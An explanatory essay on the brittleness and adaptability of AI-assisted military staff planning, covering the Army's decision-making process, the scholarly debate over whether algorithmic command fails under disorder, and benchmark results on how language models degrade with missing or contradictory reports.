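# Brittleness and Adaptability of AI-Assisted Military Staff Planning in Wargames and Exercises

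## How military staffs plan, where AI enters, and what brittleness means

In staff planning, a commander's headquarters turns a mission into an order that units can carry out. Each staff officer handles one field, such as intelligence, operations or supply. The staff studies the situation and proposes options, and the commander decides. Armies have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems, which can read a long order or sketch a plan in minutes. Some officers and scholars expect these systems to fail when war becomes confusing. Others report that staffs using them plan faster and identify more risks.

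US Army staffs plan using the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP). *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) names Field Manual 5-0 of May 2022 as the doctrine behind it. The US Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 guide for battalion, brigade and division staffs, provides techniques and planning figures for the steps.

### Seven steps at a river line

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, to hold the west bank of a river for two days against an attack from the east. Two bridges cross the river in the brigade's sector, and only the northern one can carry tanks. The fighting will probably start in 36 hours.

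The first step is receipt of mission. The staff assembles, collects maps and the division's order, and works out how much time it has. Army practice leaves at least two thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so the brigade headquarters may keep 12 of the 36 hours. As a rule of thumb, the staff spends half of that time, six hours, on the first three steps and the rest on the last four. The staff sends the battalions a short warning order at once so they can start preparing.

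In mission analysis, the second step, the staff goes through the division's order for tasks. Specified tasks are written in the order, such as "Hold the west bank" or, in an annex, keeping the northern bridge open until the division's scouts have come back across. Implied tasks are unwritten but necessary. The brigade must direct traffic at the bridge, for example, because the scouts cannot get across otherwise. The staff also lists its assumptions, which it must treat as true for now to continue planning. One is that the northern bridge will stand until the brigade has finished with it. Because so much depends on that assumption, the staff needs a branch, an alternative plan in case it proves false. The U.S. Army cautions that an unstated assumption is often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong. The commander then writes an intent, a few sentences on the purpose of the operation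 and the situation it should produce. Subordinates can act on the intent even after the plan has failed. This is the basis of mission command, in which commanders state their intent and leave subordinates free to choose how to achieve it. Critics of algorithmic command present mission command as its rival.

Next the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are possible ways to accomplish the mission, each worked out far enough to compare with the others. Suppose a brigade with three battalions develops two. In the forward COA, one battalion crosses to the east bank, delays the enemy there and withdraws over the northern bridge, while the other two dig in on the west bank. In the near-bank COA, all three stay west of the river, two on the bank and one in reserve. Each COA must be feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable to the problem, distinguishable from the alternatives, and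 complete. To judge feasibility, the staff starts from historical ratios, which allow one defender for three attackers in a deliberate defence and one for six in a delay. Against six enemy battalions of similar strength, both COAs just pass. This arithmetic is rough. The Army calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best" and gives a defender at one to three a better than 51 percent chance of success.

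The fourth step, COA analysis, usually means a wargame, a structured contest of moves and countermoves without real forces. Military colleges also run wargames as separate events, but within the MDMP the word refers to this step. The brigade acts, an officer playing the enemy reacts, and the brigade responds. Someone then has to adjudicate, or decide the outcome of the opposing moves. The staff uses the wargame to identify decision points, each stated in if-then form. For example, if the enemy reaches the last ridge before the river and the forward battalion has fallen to 60 percent of its strength, then the battalion withdraws.

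For a moderately trained staff, the Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting situation, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. A brigade's turn covers six to eight hours of fighting. Three turns, enough for about the first day at the river, take two to two and a half hours for one COA, so the two COAs take four to five of the six hours that remain. The staff then has one to two hours for COA comparison against criteria the commander approved earlier (such as expected casualties), COA approval by the commander, and orders production (writing the order). In this example, the commander approves the forward COA.

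According to the Army, a staff saves the most time by developing only one COA, a shortcut the Army reserves for cases where time is severely limited. Staff planning without AI is also a weak baseline. The foreword to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) reports that units had lost significant ability to plan in detail over the preceding decade, and that errors made early in the process cause more trouble as planning goes on. This decline predates the use of chatbots in planning. It also explains much of AI's appeal here, since a tool that drafts three COAs in the time a tired staff needs for one might give the commander a real choice again.

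### The jobs that AI takes over

AI now enters staff planning at four points: extracting tasks from an order, drafting text, generating COAs, and umpiring the wargame step.

Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, are well suited to extraction and drafting. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook and a mission report to summarize. Copilot did well, keeping the essential points through several changes of length and format. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Copilot was running on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, so the result is little guide to how often a current system would do the same, but it shows why one good answer is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Summaries also leave things out by design, and in the river example,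 a summary could omit the line about the scouts.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists generating courses of action (COAs) and forecasting their chances of success among the functions it compiled from government and industry proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental COA generator. He credits AI with speeding up planning, producing several COAs at once and reducing the staff's mental load, but warns of overfitting, in which a system matches its past examples so closely that it handles new cases badly.

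Machine umpiring is older than language models; the Army's 2020 guide already lists computer simulation as the most sophisticated form of COA analysis. An umpire has to estimate each side's combat power, but US doctrine has no formal method for this and leaves it largely to judgment, according to the Dupuy Institute, which publishes on the quantitative study of combat. There is therefore no official standard for checking an AI umpire's estimates, and its errors can be hard to spot. One error to look for is what military writers call Blue bias, in which the umpire gives the staff's own side better results than the situation warrants. A staff with such an umpire would go to the river overconfident.

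Two main kinds of system do these jobs. The first is a general language model supplied with doctrine and orders. It accepts any text, answers in prose and can switch from supply tables to the commander's intent without new programming. The second is a purpose-built COA generator, which computes over structured data such as unit positions, unit strengths, road speeds and bridge load limits. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a COA generator that uses a language model to read the order during mission analysis, so one product can combine both kinds. The paper also notes that most technical details and test results for complete COA systems are kept secret.

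Language models and purpose-built generators are likely to fail in different ways. A language model can leave a task out of a fluent list that still looks complete. A purpose-built generator will not omit a bridge that is in its database, but if the bridge is destroyed, it will keep routing tanks across until someone changes the entry from "open" to "destroyed". It may also have no field for a bridge that is standing but jammed with refugees.

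Three features of language-model systems matter for how they behave in a headquarters.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. An order and its annexes, together with doctrine and two days of incoming reports, may not fit, and any text outside the window has no effect on the answer.

Retrieval is a way around that limit. Software searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant to the question and gives the model only those. The quality of the answer then depends on the search. The Army advises people who write orders not to bury specified tasks in annexes, which suggests that this happens. A search that returns only the main body of the division's order would miss the scouts and their bridge.

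In agentic operation, a model works through a chain of steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. It might query the map, call a route calculator, read the result and revise the plan. This saves the most labour, but a wrong entry in the first step can pass through every later step before an officer checks the work. Early errors already carry forward this way in the MDMP, but an agentic model can spread them faster.

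### What a measurement of brittleness would look like

Disorder here means conditions that break a plan's assumptions, such as missing or false information, lost communications, surprise, time pressure, or an enemy who adapts. Every plan meets some of it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned holds that all planning rests on imperfect knowledge, and Gallitelli argues that forecasts based on past cases cannot predict when an enemy will do something unconventional. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin, where a thousand tosses establish the odds but do not predict the next result. It is therefore fair to judge a planning tool by how it and its users perform after a missile destroys the northern bridge, but not by whether it predicted the hour of the strike.

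Brittleness is a sharp or unannounced loss of performance when conditions move away from those for which a system's makers or users prepared it. An unannounced loss matters as much as a sharp one. Probasco and colleagues describe AI systems as prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training. For example, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Similarly, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly on pictures of Germany. They add that operators can sometimes see the decline, but not always.

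Graceful degradation is a gradual and visible loss of performance as conditions worsen. Adaptability is the ability of a tool, or of the staff using it, to restore performance after conditions change. Something is antifragile if it improves under disorder rather than merely surviving it.

To tell these apart at the river, evaluators would score the plan three times: before the bridge falls, just after it falls, and once the headquarters has replanned. They could score the plan's viability, meaning their judgment of whether the COA could be carried out with the forces, time and equipment available. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

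| Pattern | Before | Just after | After replanning | What the staff sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle, no recovery | 8 | 2 | 3 | The withdrawal route still shows as open |
| Brittle but adaptable | 8 | 2 | 7 | Nothing at first; an officer notices and the staff replans |
| Graceful degradation | 8 | 6 | 6 | A warning that the withdrawal route has gone |
| Antifragile | 8 | 6 | 9 | A warning, then a better plan than the first |

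Recovery is separate from how far the score falls, as the second row shows, and a study that scores only the final plan would miss the hour in which a battalion was stranded on the east bank. In the last row, the staff that replans has also had more time to think, so its score of 9 means little unless a second staff with the same extra time and an intact bridge stays at 8. Even then, a single recovery proves little because it may have been luck. An adaptable headquarters would come out of repeated shocks better prepared for the next.

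The middle score also depends on the plan. The near-bank COA hardly needs the northern bridge once the scouts are back, so it would lose less than the forward COA whoever had drafted it. Brittleness should therefore be judged against a staff that plans without the tool and suffers the same shock. Suppose the staff with AI starts at 9 and falls to 4, while the staff without it starts at 7 and falls to 5. The AI-assisted plan scores higher before the shock but loses three points more and ends up lower. A speed or quality score from one undisturbed run does not measure brittleness, so an evaluator who stopped before the missile would have recorded 9 against 7 and judged the tool a success.

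### Three places where it can break

When an AI-assisted headquarters fails under disorder, the fault may lie in the model, the network it needs, or the staff relying on it. Knowing which matters because the remedies differ.

The fault is in the model if it receives a correct report that the bridge is down and still routes the forward battalion over it. A researcher can test for this without soldiers by entering the report and reading the model's answer. Better training of the model, or a program that checks every route against the list of usable bridges, might fix it.

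The network is at fault if the model would have answered well but the question never reached it. Many systems run on distant servers. Johansson and Riihonen studied how to build military applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud and judged several of them practical, but they had severe concerns about access and security. Jamming may cut a command post off from its tool altogether, which everyone notices. It may also leave the screen working with a map two hours old, which is worse because staff may not realize that the northern bridge on the map is no longer there. A better model would not solve either problem, but running copies locally or clearly marking stale data might help.

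The staff is the hardest of the three to test. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, an officer who hears over the radio that a bridge is gone may still believe a screen that shows it standing. Anchoring is the tendency to let a first proposal shape all later thinking. A staff given a forward COA at the start may spend its replanning time trying to rescue it and never seriously consider the near bank.

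AI tools could also do slower harm by reducing what planners learn while they plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned places great value on that understanding, whatever becomes of the plan itself. Officers who found the assumption about the bridge in the order themselves will probably know what else depends on it, but those who received a finished list may not, and they must replan without the tool if it fails. However, a staff that spends less of its 12 hours typing could spend more of them asking what happens if the bridge is lost. Which effect is larger needs to be tested, and may well differ between a practised staff and a new one.

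### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and each can answer a different question.

Tests of models alone measure whether the output holds up when the input changes. Researchers can easily repeat them hundreds of times, with and without the bridge, but these tests cannot show whether an officer would have caught the mistake. In timed comparisons, researchers give software and human planners the same problem and compare who finishes first and whose COAs are viable. These comparisons provide evidence about brittleness only if the problem changes partway through.

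College wargames pit officers and an AI assistant against a thinking opponent. They can show how officers use the assistant's suggestions and whether a first draft anchors their thinking, but the players are usually rested and the network usually works. Trials of AI umpires test whether adjudication is consistent and whether it favours the friendly side.

A field exercise is training in which a real headquarters and real units operate against an opposing force. It can test whether the model, network and staff keep working together when the command post has to move, the radios fail and the staff have not slept. It seldom includes a second, identical headquarters working without the tool for comparison. Studies that follow headquarters over several exercises test whether staffs and their tools improve after things go wrong, and any claim that a headquarters is antifragile needs such evidence.

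## The argument that algorithmic command is brittle

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) claim that human headquarters are antifragile and AI systems are fragile. Their article, *AI Command and Staff*, published in *Military Strategy Magazine*, draws on games at the US Army War College and criticizes agentic staff planning. US Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgment, experience and the ability to inspire people, from the science of control, which includes procedures and information systems. Wilcox and Metcalf would let AI help with the science but not the art.

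Part of their case is practical and may date quickly. In an earlier experiment with theater army staff officers, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember anything beyond their context windows, and an agentic system would string together the very tasks that the models did badly. Wilcox and Metcalf grant that the technology has improved since and will go on improving. The rest of their argument concerns what such models are, so better versions would not answer it. They do not set it out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

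1. Machine-learning systems, including language models, infer from patterns in past data.
2. War keeps producing cases without precedent, such as an unexpected enemy tactic, a sudden political collapse or a new kind of technical failure.
3. Deciding in such cases takes abductive reasoning.
4. These models cannot reason abductively.
5. So when such a case arrives, their performance may collapse suddenly and unpredictably instead of declining.
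6. Mission command, by contrast, gets better in disorder.

If all six hold, an army that replaces mission command with algorithms gives up a system suited to real war for one that works only in a simplified version of it. Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence comes from two games in July 2025 with an AI assistant, and they describe it as anecdotal, so the argument depends mainly on its reasoning.

### Induction and abduction

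In one version of the river example, the enemy facing the brigade shelled the bridges in its path on the night before each of its last six attacks. Tonight shells are landing all along the west bank, but none has landed near the northern bridge.

Induction extends a past pattern to a new case. The enemy shelled bridges before all six earlier attacks and has not shelled this one, so the staff expects no attack there tomorrow. Abduction looks for the best explanation of an odd fact. Here, the enemy is shelling everything around the only bridge that can carry tanks but sparing the bridge itself, perhaps because its own tanks need it. If so, an attack is close and may open with a raid to seize the bridge, and an officer who thinks of this will send out a patrol to look for the raiders. The explanation is a guess that the staff still has to check, since the enemy may simply have bad maps.

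The Duke of Wellington called this kind of work "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". It fits abduction, which works back from visible signs to a hidden cause, better than deduction, which reasons from a rule to what must follow. Wilcox and Metcalf quote Wellington but label the work deduction.

The argument uses the word "abduction" loosely. Wilcox and Metcalf take their definitions from Barry and Wilcox (2025). *Neocentaur*, that earlier article for the Modern War Institute, defines abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Philosophers usually mean something more modest, inference to the best explanation, which a mechanic performs whenever a car will not start. Under the broad definition, unprecedented cases require abduction more or less by definition, so the argument depends on whether models can cope with such cases. Under the modest one, a language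 model can at least produce the right sort of output. Given the reports from the river, it might well suggest that the enemy wants the bridge intact, because many armies in military history have wanted the same. Whether that is real abduction or a pattern match that resembles it is debatable, but the brigade only needs to know how often the model suggests the true explanation and how many false ones it suggests as well.

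### Older versions of the argument

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the strictest claim about logic in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They hold that war demands abductive decisions, that machine learning is inductive, and that neither form of logic can replace the other. On this view, more data or computing power would not help in either tactics or strategy. They also argue, in a passage Barry and Wilcox quote, that command takes several kinds of inference and the judgment to know when to use each. The officer at the river, for example, has to notice that a pattern drawn from six cases is the wrong basis for tonight's decision. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI, and cited a former insider for the view that no known research programme could lead to general AI, which is harder to defend now than it was in 2023.

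Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to reach a similar warning. A Georgia Tech summary of their work lists four components of a decision: data about the situation; prediction, which interprets the data; judgment, which determines what to do in light of goals and values; and action. Machine learning has made prediction easier. When the price of a good falls, the goods used with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Easier prediction likewise raises the value of good data and clear judgment, both of which may be scarce in war. For example, a model might estimate a 70 percent chance of an attack at the northern bridge. Deciding whether to blow the bridge now, while the division's scouts are still on the far bank, takes judgment, and a more accurate estimate would not settle it. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes the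 human part of command more important. They do not claim that machines lack some form of reasoning, and their conclusion could hold even if the models reasoned perfectly.

Lindsay took the point further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Commercial AI developed with plentiful data, many chances to practise and the rule of law, whereas war involves uncertainty, few rehearsals and no authority above the combatants. He revives an objection from the 1980s by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas held that nobody could write correct software for such a system because the enemy might change its weapons on the day of battle and the system could not be tested realistically beforehand. Military software became reliable through repair in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter,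 and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for such repairs. A brigade with 36 hours to prepare has at least some time for them, so Parnas's objection applies most strongly to systems that must be right the first time, and less to a planning aid whose drafts officers can correct.

Gallitelli draws on military history to criticize reliance on counting. He takes three warnings from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war: comparisons of numbers leave out courage, will and the quality of the commander; the enemy reacts, so nobody can be certain what a move will achieve; and information in war is often false. His example of what happens when officials forget this is Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. Ground gained meant little in Vietnam, so the enemy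 body count became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated it to please their superiors, and even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were. According to a later work by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

Gallitelli accepts mathematical models of combat for deciding how large a force a task needs, but rejects them for forecasting who will win. Colonel Trevor Dupuy built such models and tried to include factors that simple force ratios omit, such as leadership, morale, fatigue, surprise and luck. Critics replied that these factors are too intangible to support predictions.

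He then finds the old habit in COA-GPT, an experimental generator of courses of action (COAs). It scores a plan by the casualties on each side and by a total reward, which adds 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 for the loss or retreat of a friendly unit. As described, this scoring would penalize the forward COA at the river when the forward battalion pulled back over the bridge, even though the plan is built around that withdrawal. The simulation behind the score also treats every unit's position as certain and every action's effect as measurable, and it leaves out Clausewitz's friction, the countless small things that go wrong in war.

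Gallitelli treats much of this as bad engineering that can be repaired. He proposes a successor that works with probabilities and attaches a confidence estimate to each plan. It would also revise its orders during the fight, whereas the present version gives each unit a single order at the start. Hunter and Bowen's argument rules out such a repair, because they think nobody could build a working tool of this kind.

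### Does learning from the past mean failing on the new?

These systems learn from past data, but that does not by itself mean they will fail on new cases. It matters whether they memorise the data or learn the rule behind it. Gallitelli illustrates overfitting with a product that costs $1.00 for 100 grams, $1.50 for 150 and $2.00 for 200. A model that has only memorised the three prices will get the price of 120 grams wrong, while one that has learned to divide the weight by 100 will correctly answer $1.20.

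If a shop that charges $10 a kilogram introduces a bulk discount, the old pricing rule still puts five kilograms at $50, which is now wrong, and gives no warning of the error. Applying a rule to new cases is fairly safe while the conditions behind it hold, but dangerous once they change, and an enemy has every reason to change them.

Wilcox and Metcalf make a broader claim than this example supports, that the algorithms by design inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. Their own evidence is thin because it comes from an exercise in which the model failed to raise a consideration that the human players had also missed. A better test would use problems unlike any in the training data.

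ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test AI systems on unfamiliar problems. The player has to work out how each puzzle works by acting in it. Humans can solve all of the puzzles, but leading models scored under 1 percent when the set was released in March 2026.

That result covers only the models available at release, so it can support but not prove the sceptical claim that pattern learners can never handle the unfamiliar. Any rise in scores would count against that claim, but developers can prepare for a style of puzzle, so even a high score would not cleanly measure reasoning about the unfamiliar.

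The puzzles are weak evidence either way about how models would perform in war. In a puzzle, the information on the screen is accurate, a wrong move kills no one, and no opponent studies the player to counter whatever worked last time. Military staffs have none of these guarantees. Adversaries may manipulate information to exploit automation bias, as the review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* points out, and the results of a decision take a long time to appear. An enemy who learned that the brigade's software treated shelled bridges as a sign of an coming attack could stop shelling them. A puzzle score also doesn't show whether the model gave any warning before it failed, and failing without warning is half of what brittleness means.

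An older contest shows how narrow a success in simulation can be. In 2020 an AI beat a human F-16 pilot in AlphaDogfight, a series of simulated air duels. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted that this proved much because, as Hunter and Bowen relate, a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted too closely to complex ones. The critics have a stronger case on deception and adaptation than on novelty itself.

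A model that has no good answer also won't necessarily fail suddenly. That happens only if the software keeps presenting plans with high confidence. Gallitelli wants AI systems to report their own uncertainty and hand over to a human once it passes a set threshold. If that works, the staff gets a warning and the headquarters degrades gracefully. It should work best when the disorder is visible in the data, as when half the units stop reporting. A deception is designed to look normal, so the uncertainty estimate may stay low, for the same reason that the pricing rule gave no sign of uncertainty at five kilograms.

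It is also unclear how often war is truly without precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who in their reading found no meaningful pattern in command decisions from the Korean War to the present. If this means the past is no guide at all, it is an argument against staff colleges as much as against software, because officers study the same past. Gallitelli reports that Clausewitz held a milder view, that theory drawn from history should educate a commander's judgment rather than dictate it.

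Much of staff planning is fairly routine. Barry and Wilcox estimate that a talented planner needs several hours to work out how long an infantry brigade would take to move from an airfield to its objective over difficult ground, and how much fuel and ammunition it would use. They want machines to do this calculation, but with exact methods, because they do not trust a language model's probabilities for it. The brittleness argument applies to the part of the plan that depends on judgments about the enemy. Both parts appear in the same military order, and a commander who has seen the software get the fuel right may also trust it about the enemy.

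### Do human staffs gain from disorder?

Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that mission command is antifragile has the least evidence. They do not compare headquarters before and after a shock, or compare headquarters that faced more disorder with those that faced less.

Mission command explains how a force can keep operating after its plan fails. If the northern bridge is lost while the forward battalion is on the east bank, its commander knows that the brigade wanted time, and can keep delaying the enemy and look for boats without waiting for orders. But this is adaptability, which falls short of antifragility. Armies as a whole do learn in war, but partly by losing the units and commanders that performed badly, which does little to help the headquarters of those units.

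People also fail without warning. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an assessment of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". The finding applies only in part to staffs in the field, because it concerns individual judgments and colleagues on a staff may correct one another. But an overconfident officer feels no doubt and so gives no warning, much like the pricing rule after the discount.

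Gallitelli's historical examples can be used against the same premise. His examples of bad intelligence, the attack on Pearl Harbor and the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, involved human staffs, as did his example of the body count. He presents the German offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022 as events that reasoning from experience failed to predict, but most of the people who failed to predict them were professionals.

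The critics' own accounts suggest that fatigue makes the problem worse. Barry and Wilcox expect people to accept machine solutions more readily under the duress of combat. A division operations officer told them that when a headquarters is short of people or experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional scene in which an exhausted lieutenant colonel is close to authorising a strike because the software has been right all week. The scene is plausible, but it does not fit the claim that human command thrives on disorder, because if tired officers check less, disorder weakens the judgment meant to make up for the machine's weaknesses.

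A defender could reply that the machine causes the damage and that the same officers would stay sharper without it. Barry and Wilcox cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers in which generative AI shifted people's effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to integrating the AI's response. This gives the reply some support, but the respondents were not officers under fire, and the survey does not show how well they would have worked when tired and without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes human judgment in its subtitle as both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability", which seems closer to the record than antifragility does.

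The practical conclusion would hold if staffs working without AI merely lost less from a surprise than staffs working with it, so the argument does not need antifragility.

### Plans that nobody can explain

The opposite view also has a supporter at the US Army War College. Hill, who holds a chair there, and Blair begin *Alien Oracles* (2025) with Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against the Confederate city of Vicksburg. Grant proposed to march deep into enemy territory, cut his army off from its supply lines and attack the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his ablest generals, predicted defeat, and the military thinking of the day supported him, but the plan worked. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose such plans, and they think the best ones will be the hardest to understand. A staff that trusts only what it can follow would reject them, and might lose to an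 enemy that did not.

Their main evidence is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within hours, without learning from human games. When the same company's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts thought its 37th move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Top players of the video game StarCraft II called the strategies of a third program, AlphaStar, "unimaginably unusual". These programs did not need human precedent for every good idea, which counts against the view that machine learning can only repeat what has been done before.

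Wilcox and Metcalf answer that simulated play still depends on the data behind the simulation. This reply fails for Go, because the program has the complete rules, but it has real force for war, because somebody has to write the simulator. If bridges never fall in the simulator, the program will learn nothing about losing one, however many games it plays. Even Go is a less secure example than it was. Hunter and Bowen cite a February 2023 press report of a human player beating an AI at the game, which suggests that a program that is very strong on average can still have weaknesses an opponent can find.

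Vicksburg supports the case less than it first appears to. Sherman could not see why the plan would work, but he knew Grant and had reason to trust him. No AI system has that kind of record in war planning. The example is also subject to selection bias, because writers are less likely to open with a reckless plan that failed as the experts predicted.

Hill and Blair doubt that explanations are a sound basis for trusting an AI system, because it can generate a reassuring story that bears little relation to how it reached its answer. They also don't think training officers to be sceptical is enough, because scepticism takes time. They point to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. They propose borrowing a check from the artillery, which fires only when independent calculations of the firing data agree within a tolerance.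 Several AI systems with different algorithms or training data would work on the same problem. The plan would go to the commander if they agreed; otherwise, people would look for the bias or bad data behind the disagreement.

Comparing answers from different systems is a promising way to detect failures. The systems may well disagree on an unusual case, and their disagreement would reveal a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed. But systems trained on much the same text could share a blind spot, and their agreement would then give the commander apparent confirmation of a wrong answer.

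Hill and Blair do not discuss what happens when an inexplicable plan breaks down. Subordinates can improvise only if they understand what the plan was for. Grant could at least tell his officers that he meant to take Vicksburg from the rear, and a commander with an AI-generated plan could usually state its aim too. But if nobody can explain why the forward battalion has to hold a particular ridge, its commander will not know whether the ridge still matters after a bridge is destroyed. Such a plan might be better than any a human staff could write while its assumptions held, but much harder to repair once they failed.

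### What would count for or against the argument

The argument predicts that AI-assisted staffs should lose more performance from an unfamiliar shock than from a familiar one of the same severity. Evaluators could test this by closing the northern bridge for six hours in two ways. In some runs a missile damages it, as has happened in many wars, and in others someone hacks a convoy of driverless civilian lorries and parks them across it. The tanks are delayed equally in both cases. If staffs with and without AI lose about the same amount of performance in both kinds of run, the core of the argument is wrong. If the AI-assisted staffs do markedly worse only in the lorry runs, while the software keeps producing confident plans, Wilcox and Metcalf are right on the most important point.

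Evaluators could test abduction directly by giving officers and models the same puzzling reports, like those about the unshelled bridge, in cases where the true cause is known. They could then count how often each names the cause and how often each raises a false alarm. Some of the reports should come from an opponent who is trying to mislead. Hunter and Bowen's position is the easiest to test this way, since they hold that more data and computing power cannot close the gap. It would support them if the gap persisted through several generations of models, and count heavily against them if the gap shrank steadily as the models grew.

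The claim that mission command is antifragile would be supported if a staff without AI improved more after a run of surprises than a similar staff did after the same hours of orderly training. To support their argument, Hill and Blair need examples of AI plans that experienced officers reject as unsound but that still beat a thinking opponent outside the simulation in which the system learned. They also need to count how many of the AI plans were rightly rejected.

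Whoever runs such tests should decide beforehand which cases count as unprecedented. Otherwise, whenever a model handles one well, a critic can say that the training data must have contained a precedent, and no result could count against the brittleness argument.

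## Tests of language models without a staff

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios, each based on a real engagement since 1945, and measured how far the scores fell when parts of a scenario were missing or wrong. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember from its training. In one of the 136 scenarios, a government force has to reopen the road from an airport to a besieged palace. The enemy holds a building that backs onto a crowded maternity hospital, and the government's four tanks have 18 shells between them.

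Each model drafts a course of action (COA), which can earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues divide the total by ten, so a perfect COA scores 1.

Three of the nine models also did the grading: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. A model may score answers that resemble its own more highly, and these three took the top two places overall and the top place among the open-source models. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI graders using the experts' checklists agreed with human experts about 89 percent of the time, but they were judging violations of the laws of war, not tactics. The ranking is therefore somewhat doubtful. The drops in score are more reliable, because this bias would raise a model's score both before and after the change.

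### Missing and contradictory reports

Li and colleagues imitated the fog of war by deleting 20 to 80 percent of the sentences in each scenario, using the same deletions for every model. In separate runs, they replaced tactical details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. They also compressed the three smallest models to fit weaker hardware.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Loss |
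|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of sentences deleted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 40% of sentences deleted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 60% of sentences deleted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 40% of details contradicted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 40% of details contradicted | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Compression from 16 to 4 bits | Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
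| Compression from 16 to 4 bits | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Compression from 16 to 4 bits | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Contradictory information hurt performance far more than missing information. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.10 when 40 percent of the sentences were removed and by 0.36 when 40 percent of the details were contradicted. This matters for deception because an enemy can plant a false report more easily than it can erase true ones. If reports conflict about whether the northern bridge is still standing, a good staff sends someone to look, but the models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and plan as if the other did not exist.

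When information was missing, the models relied on the figures that remained. A model that no longer had information about the terrain or civilians but still had the troop numbers would often just compare those numbers. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification, so the staff would have received a worse plan without a warning. However, the sample prompt instructs the model to draft a detailed plan and doesn't give it the option of replying that the reports are too poor. A headquarters could add that option in one sentence, and a fair test of whether models fail without warning should include it.

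The best model's performance declined gradually as up to 40 percent of the scenario text was deleted, then fell sharply between 40 and 60 percent. These results support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot degrade gracefully. The scenarios themselves may explain some of the sharp drop, because nobody can choose the right target once the sentence describing it is gone. No human planners worked from the damaged scenarios, so it is unclear whether a staff's performance would have fallen less.

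The models also did worse in difficult terrain and lopsided fights. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. When one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.76, against 0.95 in roughly even fights. Li and colleagues suspect that training data contain more conventional wars between states than insurgencies. That fits the brittleness argument, but the scores come from different battles, and city fighting may be harder for any planner.

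### A small model when the network fails

A headquarters that could lose its link to a distant server might keep a small model on its own computers. To test this option, Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop. Quantization, a form of compression, stores each of a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces precision. At four bits, Phi-3 Mini's score fell by almost half.

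Switching to a small model lowered scores more than compression did. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84, while none of the small models scored above 0.22 even before compression. A staff that switched from Opus to a small model when the jamming began would therefore still have a working model but lose most of the quality of its plans. Compliance with the laws of war also fell after compression, from 31 percent to 7.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

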